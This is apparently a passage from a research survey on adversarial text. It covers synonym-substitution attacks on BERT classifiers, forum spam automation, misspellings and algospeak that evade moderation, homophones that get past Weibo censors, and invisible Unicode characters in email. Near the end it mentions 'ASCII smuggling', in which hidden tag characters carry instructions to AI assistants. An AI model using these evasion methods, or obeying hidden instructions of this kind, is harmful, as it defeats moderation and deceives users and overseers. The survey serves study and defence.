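In 2007, Karlberger and colleagues replaced suspicious words with synonyms to get spam past word-counting filters. Jin, Jin and colleagues developed the approach into TextFooler in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019). TextFooler attacks neural networks and became a standard point of comparison. The attacker needs the classifier's scores but no knowledge of its internals.

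The program first ranks the words by deleting each in turn, as in the greedy search against the invented filter. If a deletion already changes the label, the program adds the rise in the new label's score to the drop in the old one's, which moves the word further up the list. It leaves out very common words such as "the", because replacing them would ruin the grammar. Then it works through the list from the top and does the following for each word:

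1. It looks up the 50 nearest words in a table of word vectors, which are embeddings that researchers have adjusted to bring synonyms together and push opposites apart. It measures closeness by the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v, which is u · v / (|u| |v|), and discards words below a minimum value.
2. It discards words that are a different part of speech from the original.
3. It puts each remaining word into the text and compares the result with the previous version, using a separate network that turns whole sentences into vectors. It discards words that make the two too dissimilar.
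4. It submits the remaining versions to the classifier. If at least one of them changes the label, it chooses the one among these that is most similar to the original text, and stops. Otherwise it keeps the version with the lowest score for the correct label and goes on to the next word.

The minimum cosine similarity in the first step strongly affects the results. Jin and colleagues report it as 0.7, but later studies of TextFooler list 0.5.

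The prize advertisement has a spam score of 0.88, and the ranking again puts "free" first and "prize" second. Suppose the vectors suggest "freely", "loose", "gratis" and "complimentary" for "free". The second step removes "freely" because it is an adverb, and the third removes "loose" because it has the wrong meaning here. If "gratis" has the weight 0.9 and "complimentary" 0.7, the score falls to 0.80 with "gratis" and 0.77 with "complimentary". Neither changes the label, so the program keeps "complimentary", which lowers the score more, and moves on to "prize". Suppose "award" has the weight −0.1 and "trophy" −0.6. The score is then 0.48 with "award" and 0.35 with "trophy". Both versions pass the filter, and the program chooses "award" because it is closer in meaning to "prize", even though "trophy" lowers the score further. The result is "You won a complimentary award. Click the link to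 claim it." The attack has taken 16 queries, including four for the replacements that passed the checks.

TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% on single sentences from film reviews, and from 97.0% to 6.6% on Yelp reviews. An LSTM's accuracy on full-length film reviews fell from 89.8% to 0.3% after the program replaced an average of one word in twenty. Longer texts require more queries. Attacking BERT took 166 for a 20-word sentence and 4,403 for an 885-word news article. The attack depends on ranking the words. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words in random order, BERT still labelled 68.3% of the film-review sentences correctly.

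Two results are less encouraging for a spammer. In a test of fake-news detection, TextFooler easily made real articles look fake but had much more trouble making fake ones look real. DeepWordBug had a similar imbalance on Enron emails. TextFooler's altered texts also transferred poorly between classifiers. When altered film reviews fooled one network, the others still labelled them correctly 75% to 90% of the time, so a spammer who practises on a substitute classifier could expect most altered messages to fail against the real filter.

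### Genetic search and BERT-Attack

TextFooler never revisits a word it has replaced. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, had used a genetic algorithm instead. It starts with 60 copies of the original text and replaces one randomly chosen word in each. To choose the replacement, the program finds the eight nearest words in the table of vectors, uses a language model to keep the four that fit best into the sentence, and picks the one that most increases the score for the wrong label.

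If none of the 60 versions fools the classifier, the program breeds a new generation. It keeps the best version and picks pairs of parents, favouring those with higher scores for the wrong label. Each word in a child comes at random from one parent or the other, and the program then replaces one more word. Two replacements that have little effect separately can therefore end up in the same text and fool the classifier together. The program stops after 20 generations.

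The attack fooled an LSTM on 97% of film reviews, changing 14.7% of the words on average. Making the same kind of replacements one after another, without breeding, succeeded on 52%. In one review, changing "terrible acting, terrible plot" to "horrific acting, horrific plot", along with a few similar replacements, moved the network's classification from negative with 78% confidence to positive with 60%.

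*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) replaced the table of vectors with BERT, a model trained on huge amounts of text to predict missing words. The table gives "free" the same neighbours in "free prize" and "free the prisoners", while BERT's suggestions depend on the sentence. The program gives BERT the complete text and takes up to 48 of its most probable words for each position. It does not hide the word to be replaced, because BERT would then rate "I like the dog" as highly as "I like the cat". For reviews, it also uses a dictionary to remove opposites, since BERT does not distinguish them from synonyms.

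The table compares the three attacks on classifiers built with BERT. Each entry gives the accuracy under attack, the share of words changed, and the average number of queries per text.

| Texts | Accuracy before | Genetic attack | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 90.9% | 45.7%; 4.9%; 6,493 | 13.6%; 6.1%; 1,134 | 11.4%; 4.4%; 454 |
| Yelp reviews | 95.6% | 31.0%; 10.1%; 6,137 | 6.6%; 12.8%; 743 | 5.1%; 4.1%; 273 |
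| News articles, 4 topics | 94.2% | 51%; 16.9%; 3,495 | 12.5%; 22.0%; 357 | 10.6%; 15.4%; 213 |
| Fake or real news | 97.8% | 58.3%; 1.1%; 28,508 | 19.3%; 11.7%; 4,403 | 15.5%; 1.1%; 1,558 |

BERT-Attack outperforms the other two attacks on almost every measure, but the three have different rules for acceptable replacements. The genetic attack has the strictest limits on word similarity, and BERT-Attack has none. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of BERT-Attack's substitutes are antonyms of the original word or unrelated to it. *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (2020), which describes a related attack that succeeded more than 90% of the time, also acknowledges that some of the attack's substitutes are not synonyms.

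Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, measured how much BERT-Attack's success depends on its freedom in choosing replacement words. On news articles, the attack succeeded 79% of the time. Its success rate fell to 21% when they required each replacement to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original word, the minimum they list for TextFooler.

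### Do the replacements keep the meaning?

People checked altered texts from all three attacks, and most of their labels still fit the original texts. In the test by Jin and colleagues, people gave 92% of the altered film-review sentences the same label as the originals, and rated their similarity to the originals at 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. Alzantot and colleagues reported that 92.3% of their volunteers' labels matched the original ones. For BERT-Attack, people labelled 85% of altered film reviews correctly, compared with 91% of unaltered ones.

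Morris and colleagues thought that asking people about similarity led to favourable answers, because two long texts that differ in only a few words look similar whatever those words are. They instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), where 4 meant "agree". TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70. In one case, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

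A grammar checker found that half of TextFooler's altered texts, and 32% of those from the genetic attack, had more errors than the originals. Many were errors that people rarely make. The checker flagged "a" before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick", 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the altered texts. People shown a mix of original and altered sentences from film reviews could tell them apart 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

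Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's rules until people agreed, on average, that the meaning was the same. This required a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 between each word and its replacement, and 0.98 between the original and altered texts. They also rejected any replacement that introduced a grammatical error. The table shows the effect on attacks against BERT.

| Texts | Meaning preserved, original rules | Meaning preserved, strict rules | Success rate, original rules | Success rate, strict rules |
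|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Film-review sentences | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The limit on word similarity caused most of the drop in success rate. Without it, but with the other two rules kept, the success rate on these texts rose again to between 53% and 87%. Dropping the grammar check added about one percentage point. A better search also helped little under the strict rules. The genetic algorithm raised the success rate on film-review sentences from 10.6% to 12.0%, but it needed 4,432 queries per sentence instead of 27.

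These limits also exclude some good replacements. Hauser and colleagues found that people accepted a number of substitutes whose cosine similarity was well below 0.9. Researchers use these measures in place of human judgement because asking people about every text is slow and expensive, as *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) explains. The measures are often neural networks themselves, and *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) proposes testing them by attacking them in the same way as the classifiers.

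Hauser and colleagues reached the harshest verdict on replacement attacks. They showed online workers single replacements, with about eleven words of context, and asked whether the meaning was preserved, on a scale from 1 to 7. Only 24% of TextFooler's replacements and 7% of BERT-Attack's scored above 5, "somewhat agree". Most attacks change several words, and Hauser and colleagues counted an altered text as valid only if every replacement in it was acceptable. They estimated the share of valid texts as

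P(valid) ≈ p(1) · q + p(2) · q² + p(3) · q³ + …

Here p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words, and q is the share of replacements that people accept. With q = 0.24, a text with one changed word has a 24% chance of being valid, one with two changed words about 6%, and one with three just over 1%. The formula gave around 4% for TextFooler and less than 2% for BERT-Attack. It treats the replacements in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes the estimate too generous, because several changes together look worse than each alone.

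The original label can still be correct for a text that fails this test. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people to judge film and service reviews of up to 50 words, half of them altered by one of nine attacks. The participants correctly labeled 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the altered texts, but the results varied widely by attack. They correctly labeled 85.9% of TextFooler's texts, which is not significantly worse than the originals, and 71.1% of BERT-Attack's. For two other attacks that take their substitutes from a language model, the figure was 55.4%, close to guessing.

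Nearly all of TextFooler's texts fail the test of Hauser and colleagues, but most pass that of Dyrmishi and colleagues. The studies used different texts, but the results differ mainly because the first tested whether the meaning stayed the same and the second tested whether readers would still give the text the same label. If a review calls a film's "motorbike" sappy, the wording is odd, but a reader can still tell whether the reviewer liked the film. Whether TextFooler exposes a real weakness in BERT depends on whether an attack must preserve the whole meaning or only the label.

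The participants also suspected that a computer had altered 60.3% of the altered texts, compared with 21.4% of the originals. Unclear meaning raised suspicion more than bad grammar did. Participants suspected 87% of the altered texts that they found least clear and 26% of those they found clearest. The questionnaire had told them that a program had replaced words in some of the texts, so they were looking for signs of it. Someone skimming an inbox would probably notice less.

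### Which standard fits which use

Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that spam and phishing have to convince people, so an attack that produces awkward text is no real threat. Others doubt that a changed text has to look unchanged. Chen, Gao and colleagues asked in the title of a 2022 paper why adversarial perturbations should be imperceptible. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues had argued that researchers who claim to study security should be able to describe at least one plausible situation in which a real attacker would face the rules they assume.

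A spammer does not have to preserve a message's meaning, because the recipient never sees the original. Changing "free prize" to "free voucher" would fail a strict test of meaning, but the advertisement would work just as well if people still clicked the link. The correct label stays the same, because the message is still spam as long as it makes an unwanted offer.

Awkward wording does put off some customers, but a spammer may still sell more by using it. If a set of replacements doubles the number of messages that reach the inbox but puts off 40% of the people who would otherwise have bought something, sales still rise by 20%, since 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. Storm's sales came from a tiny fraction of recipients, so its operators didn't need to convince the typical one. Awkward wording is a bigger problem for a fraudster who poses as a bank, so the argument of Dyrmishi and colleagues is much stronger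 for phishing than for advertising. They also agree that the right criteria depend on the situation.

| Purpose of the changed text | What it has to achieve | What does not matter |
|---|---|---|
| Testing whether a classifier copes with rewording | The same meaning and correct grammar, in the judgement of people | How many queries the search takes |
| Advertising spam | A reader who understands the offer and can respond to it | Similarity to an earlier version |
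| Phishing | A reader who believes the message is genuine | Similarity to an earlier version |
| Getting a copied essay past a plagiarism checker | The same content in grammatical, unsuspicious prose | Similarity in wording |
| Making a classifier more robust through training | The same correct label | Whether readers notice the change |

The last row follows Zhang and colleagues, who accept visibly broken text only for this purpose. The strict rules of Morris and colleagues make sense for the first row, because a researcher testing whether BERT understands that "spotless" can be praise learns nothing from a replacement that changes "ride" to "motorbike".

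TextFooler's rules do not describe a spammer very well. They require the altered text to stay more similar to the original than a spammer needs, and they assume the attacker can see the classifier's score, which email providers do not show senders. Spammers can also discard the old advertisement and write a new one, an option these attacks leave out.

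## How people evade moderation in forums and comments, 2011 to 2026

By 2011, spammers could buy programs that posted many versions of the same advertisement to web forums, blogs and guestbooks. That year, Shin, Gupta and Myers examined one of the most popular, XRumer, in *The Nuts and Bolts of a Forum Spam Automator*. They studied its documentation and ran its demonstration version against their own forum, because a full test would have meant posting spam on other people's sites.

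Spammers post links on forums because visitors may click on them and because search engines may rank the advertised site higher when a forum links to it. Blocklisting or shutting down a forum would also block access to its useful posts, so the forum's operators have to keep the spam out themselves.

### Automated posting

XRumer's companion program finds suitable forums by entering keywords into search engines. XRumer registers an account on each forum, opening a Gmail address for the confirmation message if the spammer has not supplied one. Many forums use a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. XRumer can do simple sums, retype a phrase and look up trivia answers in a list. It can send harder picture puzzles to paid services, which charged about $1 per 1,000 puzzles. Once logged in, XRumer looks for a discussion that matches the spammer's keywords, then for a section such as "Off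 topic". If it finds neither, it posts in the most visited discussion.

The spammer writes a template with alternatives, such as {Hi!|Hello!|What's up!}, and XRumer picks one for each post. With three alternatives in each of eight places, one template can produce 3⁸ = 6,561 different messages. Other template commands choose a French greeting for a forum whose address ends in .fr, or insert typos.

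XRumer can also make an account look trustworthy. It can post a question from one account and answer it with an advertisement from another. It can search for other people's questions and post fitting answers copied from elsewhere on the web, which helps on forums that forbid links until a user has made five to ten posts. Relay computers hide the spammer's network address.

Shin and colleagues found that XRumer could be identified by its requests to the forum rather than by the text of its posts. It used an outdated version of HTTP and, by default, listed the page it was requesting as the page it had come from. They warned that XRumer's developers could fix these flaws, and recommended that forums vary their registration forms so that no tool could learn them all. XRumer was still important enough to study in 2026, when Vastel, Sama and colleagues described in *BotmasterLabs* how it and a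 CAPTCHA solver called XEvil had scaled up forum spam.

### Spelling around banned words

Forum members also change their spelling when a platform restricts the words they use. In 2012 Instagram stopped showing search results for some tags popular among people who encourage eating disorders. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016) summarises a study by Chancellor, De Choudhury and colleagues of 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 that encouraged eating disorders. Users largely replaced the banned tags with altered spellings, such as "thightgap" and "thygap" for "thighgap". The 17 restricted tags had an average of 40 variants each, and "thighgap" had 107.

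Posts with the new tags received 15% to 30% more likes and comments than posts with the original tags, and they mentioned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts from the wider community. De Choudhury attributed the extra engagement to searches now turning up dozens of related tags instead of one, which gave users more posts to respond to. The most committed members may also have been the ones who learned the new tags, in which case the ban did not cause all of the difference. *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) reports that some users later stopped using tags and other textual clues, so a text filter had nothing to match.

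In China, users of the social network Sina Weibo disguise words to get political posts past censors. Many Chinese words sound alike, and "river crab" came to mean censorship because it sounds almost like "harmonise", the slang term for it. Censors can ban popular substitutes like this, so Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert (2015) wrote a program that keeps producing new ones (*Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions*).

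The program splits a banned word into characters and finds other characters with the same sound, ignoring tone. It scores each combination by

score = p(c₁) + p(c₂) + … + p(cₙ)

where p(c) is the percentile of a character's frequency among all characters with its sound. The program then picks at random from the 20 highest-scoring combinations. Common characters make the result easier to read, and they also occur in many harmless posts, so a censor who bans the combination will block those too.

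To test this, the researchers used new accounts to repost 608 posts that Weibo had censored, each in its original wording and with homophones.

| Result | Original wording | Homophones |
|---|---|---|
| Posts submitted | 608 | 608 |
| Became visible to other users | 552 | 576 |
| Removed within 48 hours from an account that stayed active | 31 | 177 |
| Average time before such a removal | 1.3 hours | 3.9 hours |
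| Still visible after 48 hours | 326 | 337 |

The homophones delayed removal but hardly changed how many posts survived. The delay is also less certain than it appears from the averages, which leave out 195 original posts and 62 altered ones that disappeared for other reasons, such as blocked accounts. More than half of both the original and the altered posts survived, probably because the accounts had no followers and many of the topics were old.

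Three Chinese speakers then read each altered post, and for 605 of the 608, at least two reported no difficulty understanding the post. But they correctly guessed all the original words in only 30% of readings. They seem to have understood the general meaning of many posts without identifying every original word.

Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues also estimated how much work it would take to stop the method. The homophones for an average banned word matched 5,510 of 11.7 million ordinary posts. At Weibo's volume of about 100 million posts a day, that would produce some 47,000 false positives daily. A censor who reads 50 posts a minute would need more than 15 hours to check them. For all 422 banned words in the study, the matches would total nearly 20 million a day, equal to about a fifth of all Weibo posts, though this counts a post twice if it matches two words. The estimate assumes that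 people have to check the matches, but a program that considers context could now do much of this work, even if it made mistakes.

### Attacks on toxicity classifiers

Many Western platforms and publishers rely on classifiers that score comments for toxicity. The best known is Perspective, one of the services that TextBugger evaded. Google and its subsidiary Jigsaw launched it in 2017. They trained it on comments that panels of ten people had rated. They defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion.

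Within weeks of Perspective's launch, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues took nine toxic comments from its website and misspelled the insults by hand (*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, 2017). The toxicity scores of all nine fell from at least 79% to 20% or less. A misspelling that worked in one comment usually worked in others, so an attacker could compile a dictionary of them.

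A year later, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) retried the same edits in *All You Need is "Love"* and found that most had lost much of their effect. They then deleted all the spaces and added the word "love", as in "It'sstupidandwrong love". The table shows Perspective's scores for four of the comments.

| Comment | Misspelling | 2017, before → after | 2018, before → after | 2018, no spaces plus "love" |
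|---|---|---|---|---|
| "If you think differently you're an idiot" (end of a longer comment) | idiiot | 84% → 20% | 95% → 94% | 35% |
| "They're stupid, it's getting warmer, we should enjoy it while it lasts" | st.upid | 86% → 2% | 92% → 38% | 37% |
| "They are stupid and ignorant with no class" | st.upid, ig.norant | 91% → 11% | 97% → 53% | 37% |
| "It's stupid and wrong" | stuipd | 89% → 17% | 88% → 82% | 35% |

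All nine comments ended up below 40%, the threshold under which Perspective labeled a comment unlikely to be toxic. Eight scored between 35% and 37%, regardless of the comment's content. Hosseini and colleagues had found that Perspective gave most random strings of letters a score of 34%, so it probably treated a comment without spaces as one long unknown word.

Gröndahl and colleagues also attacked seven published hate-speech classifiers. The table shows the hate-speech F1 scores for two of them, a logistic regression that counts short character sequences and an LSTM that takes whole words as input.

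| Change to the hateful posts | Character model | Word model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Two letters swapped inside words | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Digits in place of letters | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| A space inserted in each word | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| All spaces removed | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| 10 to 50 common English words added | 0.48 | 0.27 |

A word model uses spaces to separate words, so it treats a post without spaces as a single unknown token, and the label depends on how it handles that token. Adding "love", a good word attack with a single word, shifts the result towards "harmless". Removing spaces and adding "love" together reduced the scores of all five word models to 0.01 or less and those of the two character models to 0.52 and 0.55. Retraining on altered posts repaired most of the damage from the other changes, but removing spaces still defeated the word models because they could only learn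 each complete post as if it were one word.

Later attacks have been just as effective against newer classifiers. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence and lists examples of such attacks. In one from 2024, look-alike and invisible characters cut a hate-speech classifier's accuracy from 91.8% to 13.1%. In another, from 2023, a language model wrote texts to evade a hate-speech classifier, and 90.7% of them succeeded.

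### How people misspell on purpose

The edits in these experiments followed rules that researchers had invented. Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, instead collected more than 600,000 altered spellings from 18 million texts that people had written online, many of them abusive. Their program, Anthro, gives every word a code for its sound. It keeps the first letters, drops the later vowels, and turns the remaining consonants into digits, using the same digit for similar sounds. It also reads "0" as "o" and "@" as "a". Anthro treats words as spellings of one another if they have the same code and a small edit distance, so it groups "republikan" with "republican".

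People disguise words more inventively than automated attacks do. They repeat letters ("dirrrty"), insert hyphens ("de-pres-sion"), spell by sound, and capitalize part of a word to add an insult ("democRATs"). The automated attack TextBugger makes random edits that can turn "dumb" into "dub" or "garbage" into "gabrage". Readers found these edits harder to understand than people's own, and less like something a person would write.

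Le and colleagues searched 34 million comments on news sites for altered spellings of offensive words. They found 55.7% of the spellings produced by Anthro, but only 7.1% of those produced by TextBugger, which invents its misspellings. Some of this gap is inevitable because Anthro collects its spellings from real comments. Still, it suggests that testing a classifier only on invented misspellings leaves out many that people use, while including many that are rare in practice.

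Human spellings are also harder to correct. After the researchers added a spelling corrector and programs that undo accents and look-alike characters, Anthro still fooled BERT and a related model in 74% of cases on average, while TextBugger did so in 66%. Spelling correctors are designed for common typing errors and usually fix only words within a few edits of a dictionary word, so a writer can evade them by repeating a letter enough times.

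Perspective coped fairly well with human spellings that had not been selected to fool it. On 200 toxic comments, its precision (apparently the share of these comments it recognised) fell from 0.95 to 0.82 when such spellings replaced half of the text at random. It fell to 0.12 when the attacker tried both human and TextBugger spellings and kept whichever worked best. The 0.82 figure probably describes everyday comments better, because most people do not test their spelling against a classifier. *CRYPTEXT* (2023), which presents a database of human spellings, accordingly does not count every altered text as an adversarial example.

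### Algospeak

Users can also replace a whole word, such as writing "unalive" for "kill". People call such vocabulary algospeak because it is meant to get past a platform's algorithms while remaining clear to other users. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, studied the trade-off between these two aims. They wrote 20 false sentences about COVID-19 and disguised each in seven ways. For each way, they made five versions with one to five words replaced, starting with the words that mattered most for detection, which gave 700 altered sentences.

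Seven language models then did two tasks. They judged whether each sentence was misinformation, and they tried to restore the original words. For each type of disguise, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

P(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(m − m₀)))

Here m is the number of replaced words, k sets how steeply the curve falls, and m₀ is the number of replaced words at which the success rate drops to half. The table gives m₀ for the small model GPT-4o-mini. The fit was poor for some restoration results, so those figures are rough.

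| Disguise | Words replaced before half of the sentences escape detection | Words replaced before the model fails to restore half |
|---|---|---|
| Code words | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Emoji | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Paraphrases | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| Abbreviations | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Misspellings that form another word | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Spelling by sound | 5.2 | more than 5 |
| Misspellings that form no word | more than 5 | more than 5 |

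A disguise is most useful when readers still understand it after the classifier has failed. Code words evaded detection best, but GPT-4o-mini lost track of the original words long before it stopped recognising the sentences as false. A stranger may be equally puzzled by a new code word, while group members who already know it are not. Fillies and colleagues expect this shared knowledge to change the point at which readers get lost. They did not measure this, since they used language models instead of human readers.

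Explaining the tricks to a language model helps a little. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) put a detailed classification of coded language into the instructions for three models and tested them on 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky. Compared with the best earlier classification, theirs raised accuracy by 3.8 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 2.1 for DeepSeek V4 and 0.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

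### Disguised Chinese characters

People writing in Chinese can also disguise a character by changing its shape. The character 加 ("add") consists of the parts 力 and 口, which a user can type separately or replace with the similar-looking Japanese letters カ and ロ. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared how twelve language models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, labelled 980 posts before and after such changes. The two people who checked the disguised characters recognised 99% of them, even without context.

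The share of harmful posts that the models missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the share of other posts that they wrongly flagged rose by 4.7 points. These increases are far smaller than those in the attacks on older classifiers, although nobody here searched for the most damaging edit to each post. Individual decisions changed more often than the averages suggest. The models kept only 75.7% of their correct labels, but overall accuracy fell by just 5 points, so the disguise must also have turned many wrong labels into right ones. Some of the human labels were debatable, because two people labelling the posts independently often disagreed.

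People also use homophones to disguise abuse. *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (2025) cites a 2024 test in which many leading language models had low detection rates for toxic posts disguised with homophones or emoji. *Breaking the Cloak!* (2025) presents a method that links characters with the same sound, looks for matches in a list of toxic words, and uses a language model to rule out accidental matches. A censor could run the same program with a list of political words. Likewise, the technique that Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues developed to protect free speech can help someone spread abuse.

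### Why forums are harder to filter than email

Comments are short, so a filter has few words to classify. The tweets that Gröndahl and colleagues used averaged about 20 words, while the Enron emails in the DeepWordBug tests averaged 190. When a spammer disguises one suspicious word in an email, others usually remain, but a single edit to "It's stupid and wrong" hides the only insult.

An email spammer has to get past the filter and still be understood by strangers, whereas members of a forum can learn a code from one another. On Instagram, groups of users learned dozens of spellings for each tag. By the time the operator has collected enough examples of a new spelling to train a classifier, the group may have switched to another.

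Email providers can reject much spam based on the server that sent it. Forum operators often know little more than an account name and a network address, and XRumer can replace both. Shin and colleagues pointed out that blocking all relay computers would also shut out people with good reasons to hide, such as users of dissident forums. The sender's history is even less helpful when regular members disguise their own words, since their accounts are genuine and may be years old.

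Ordinary comments also contain many of the features that filters use to detect abuse. In 2018, Gröndahl and colleagues raised Perspective's toxicity score for "I am so tired" from 6% to 85% by adding a swear word. Four of the hate-speech classifiers they tested labelled between 60% and 77% of offensive but not hateful tweets as hate. Adding "not" to "It's stupid and wrong" lowered Perspective's score only from 89% to 83% in 2017, and *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) still describes negated insults as a weakness of the service. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) explains that most of Perspective's training comments that mentioned race, religion or gender were toxic, so it learned to treat those words as evidence of toxicity, even when people were only describing themselves.

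A filter that treats unusual spelling as suspicious would make similar mistakes with slang, jokes and written dialect. People whose harmless comments keep being removed then have a reason to disguise their words too, so the disguise no longer distinguishes them from abusers. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the end date for Perspective and cites lower demand for a separate tool now that AI has advanced, but any replacement will have to handle the same comments.

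Operators can keep the original tag searchable instead of banning each new spelling, which gives users less reason to invent another. Chancellor and colleagues suggested that Instagram keep the eating-disorder tags searchable, show links to organisations that offer help, and suggest tags about recovery instead of similar ones.

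## Invisible characters and hidden text in email, 2018 to 2026

Readers who don't know a code word such as "unalive" have to work out its meaning, and they may fail. Email senders can avoid this problem by changing the text that the filter receives without changing what appears on the screen.

Computers store text as numbers. Unicode, the standard that nearly all software follows, assigns numbers to more than 140,000 characters. Fonts supply the characters' shapes, but some characters have no shape because they only control layout. A soft hyphen marks where a long word may break and is visible only if the line ends there. *Institutional Books* (2026), which describes software for cleaning up scanned books, explains that a zero-width space marks possible line breaks in languages that put no visible spaces between words, such as Thai and Khmer.

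If a sender puts a zero-width space in the middle of "free", the recipient still reads "You won a free prize", but a spam filter may treat the altered word as unknown, just as it might treat "fr3e". If the sender splits "prize" in the same way, the advertisement may reach the inbox without a visible misspelling.

Senders can also hide ordinary words. Most email uses HTML, which can set the size, colour or position of text so that the recipient doesn't see it. If "See you at the meeting on Monday" is hidden in the advertisement's code, the invented filter still counts the words and delivers the message. This is a good word attack that hides the added words, which might otherwise puzzle the recipient. Security companies call it hidden text salting.

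Both tricks are older than the neural networks they are now used against. Kopriva (2025), in *An unusual "shy z-wasp" phishing*, traces soft hyphens in malicious email back to at least 2010. In 2018 the security company Avanan found attackers using zero-width characters in links to get past Microsoft's Office 365 filters. In a 2021 blog post, Microsoft reported a steady rise in the use of soft hyphens and a similar character called a word joiner, and described campaigns that broke up every word with them. The message Kopriva received in January 2025 combined zero-width joiners in the title with soft hyphens everywhere else.

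### Four ways to change the codes

*Fall of Giants* (2021) presented itself as the first study of zero-width characters as an attack on machine learning. A few months later, *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) tested these characters along with three other changes that a reader cannot see or is unlikely to notice.

| Change | What the computer stores | What a person sees |
|---|---|---|
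| Invisible character | "free" with a zero-width space inside | free |
| Homoglyph | "paypal" with a Cyrillic "а" | paypal |
| Reordering | "4321" with an instruction to display it from right to left | 1234 |
| Deletion | "frxee" with a backspace after the "x" | free |

Boucher and colleagues' program needs only the model's outputs. It starts with 32 randomly altered versions of a text, combines them over at most ten rounds, and keeps the versions that do the most damage. In most tests it could make up to five changes per text. They attacked five freely available models and three commercial services, which between them translated text, detected toxic comments, compared sentences, found names and recognised emotions.

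Homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions reduced the performance of IBM's toxicity classifier by up to 75%. In one example, the toxicity score of "You are a coward and a fool" fell from 96.8% to 8.2%. Google Translate translated "paypal", written with a Cyrillic "а", as the Russian word for "father". With ten changes, the invisible attacks fooled a sentence-comparison model about as often as DeepWordBug, TextBugger and other visible attacks.

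In the sentence-comparison task, the attacker tried to produce each of the three possible labels for every pair of sentences, and succeeded in up to 80.0% of attempts. This figure overstates the attack's effect, because one of the three labels is the correct one, so an attacker who changes nothing succeeds about a third of the time. If all the attempts at the correct label succeeded, the rate for the two wrong labels was 70%. An attacker who saw only labels succeeded in 79.6% of all attempts. The label-only result is relevant to email because a sender can at best find out whether a test message arrived.

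Invisible characters had no effect on IBM's toxicity classifier, on a BERT model that finds names, or on a DistilBERT model that recognises emotions. Boucher and colleagues think that these models' tokenisers probably discard the characters. If so, whether the trick works depends on a software detail that a sender cannot see. None of the eight systems was an email filter, but invisible characters can be used outside the laboratory. Salman and colleagues confirmed that they survive delivery to real phones by text message.

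### The tag characters of 2026

Unicode has a block of invisible tag characters that mirror ordinary Latin letters, digits and punctuation. The block was meant for marking a text's language, a use that has largely died out. During 2025, security researchers often demonstrated that an attacker could use these characters to write instructions that a person would not see but an AI assistant might follow, a technique they called ASCII smuggling. In early 2026, researchers at Microsoft were searching email for hidden instructions to AI assistants.

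According to a 2026 Microsoft blog post, the first version of the company's search rule flagged every message that contained a tag character, which repeatedly caused false alarms on messages with the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales. Unicode encodes each of these emoji as a plain flag followed by invisible tag letters, such as "gbwls" for Wales. After Microsoft exempted these flags, most of the remaining matches came from email security systems, mailbox providers, and researchers who were testing or forwarding samples.

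On 8 February the rule matched about 21,000 messages. The next day it matched more than 1.3 million. The messages offered business loans and credit lines, and contained no instructions for an AI assistant. Their senders had put a single invisible tag character inside words such as "funding". A filter that looks for "funding" may find only "fun" and "ding" with an unfamiliar character between them. Senders had long done the same with zero-width spaces, but the number of messages was new, as was the choice of a character that filters might not remove.

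The number of matches peaked at 2.37 million on 26 February. The senders almost stopped at weekends. By late March, weekday volume had fallen by roughly 80%, and it dropped sharply again after 15 May, about three months after the start. These dates cover only the senders' use of tag characters. Fortra, another security company, had documented the same campaign before the senders adopted them, and the campaign continued after they had largely stopped using them.

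About 96% of the matches came from senders with finance-themed web domains, 148 of which were active on the first day. The names of the twenty busiest domains were made from 28 words, including "boost", "capital" and "rocket". The senders distributed the mail through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing service that replaces the links in its customers' messages with links to its own tracking domains. In 2007 a blocklisted link could outweigh all of a spammer's synonyms in a message's SpamAssassin score, but blocklisting these tracking domains would also have blocked newsletters from ActiveCampaign's honest customers.

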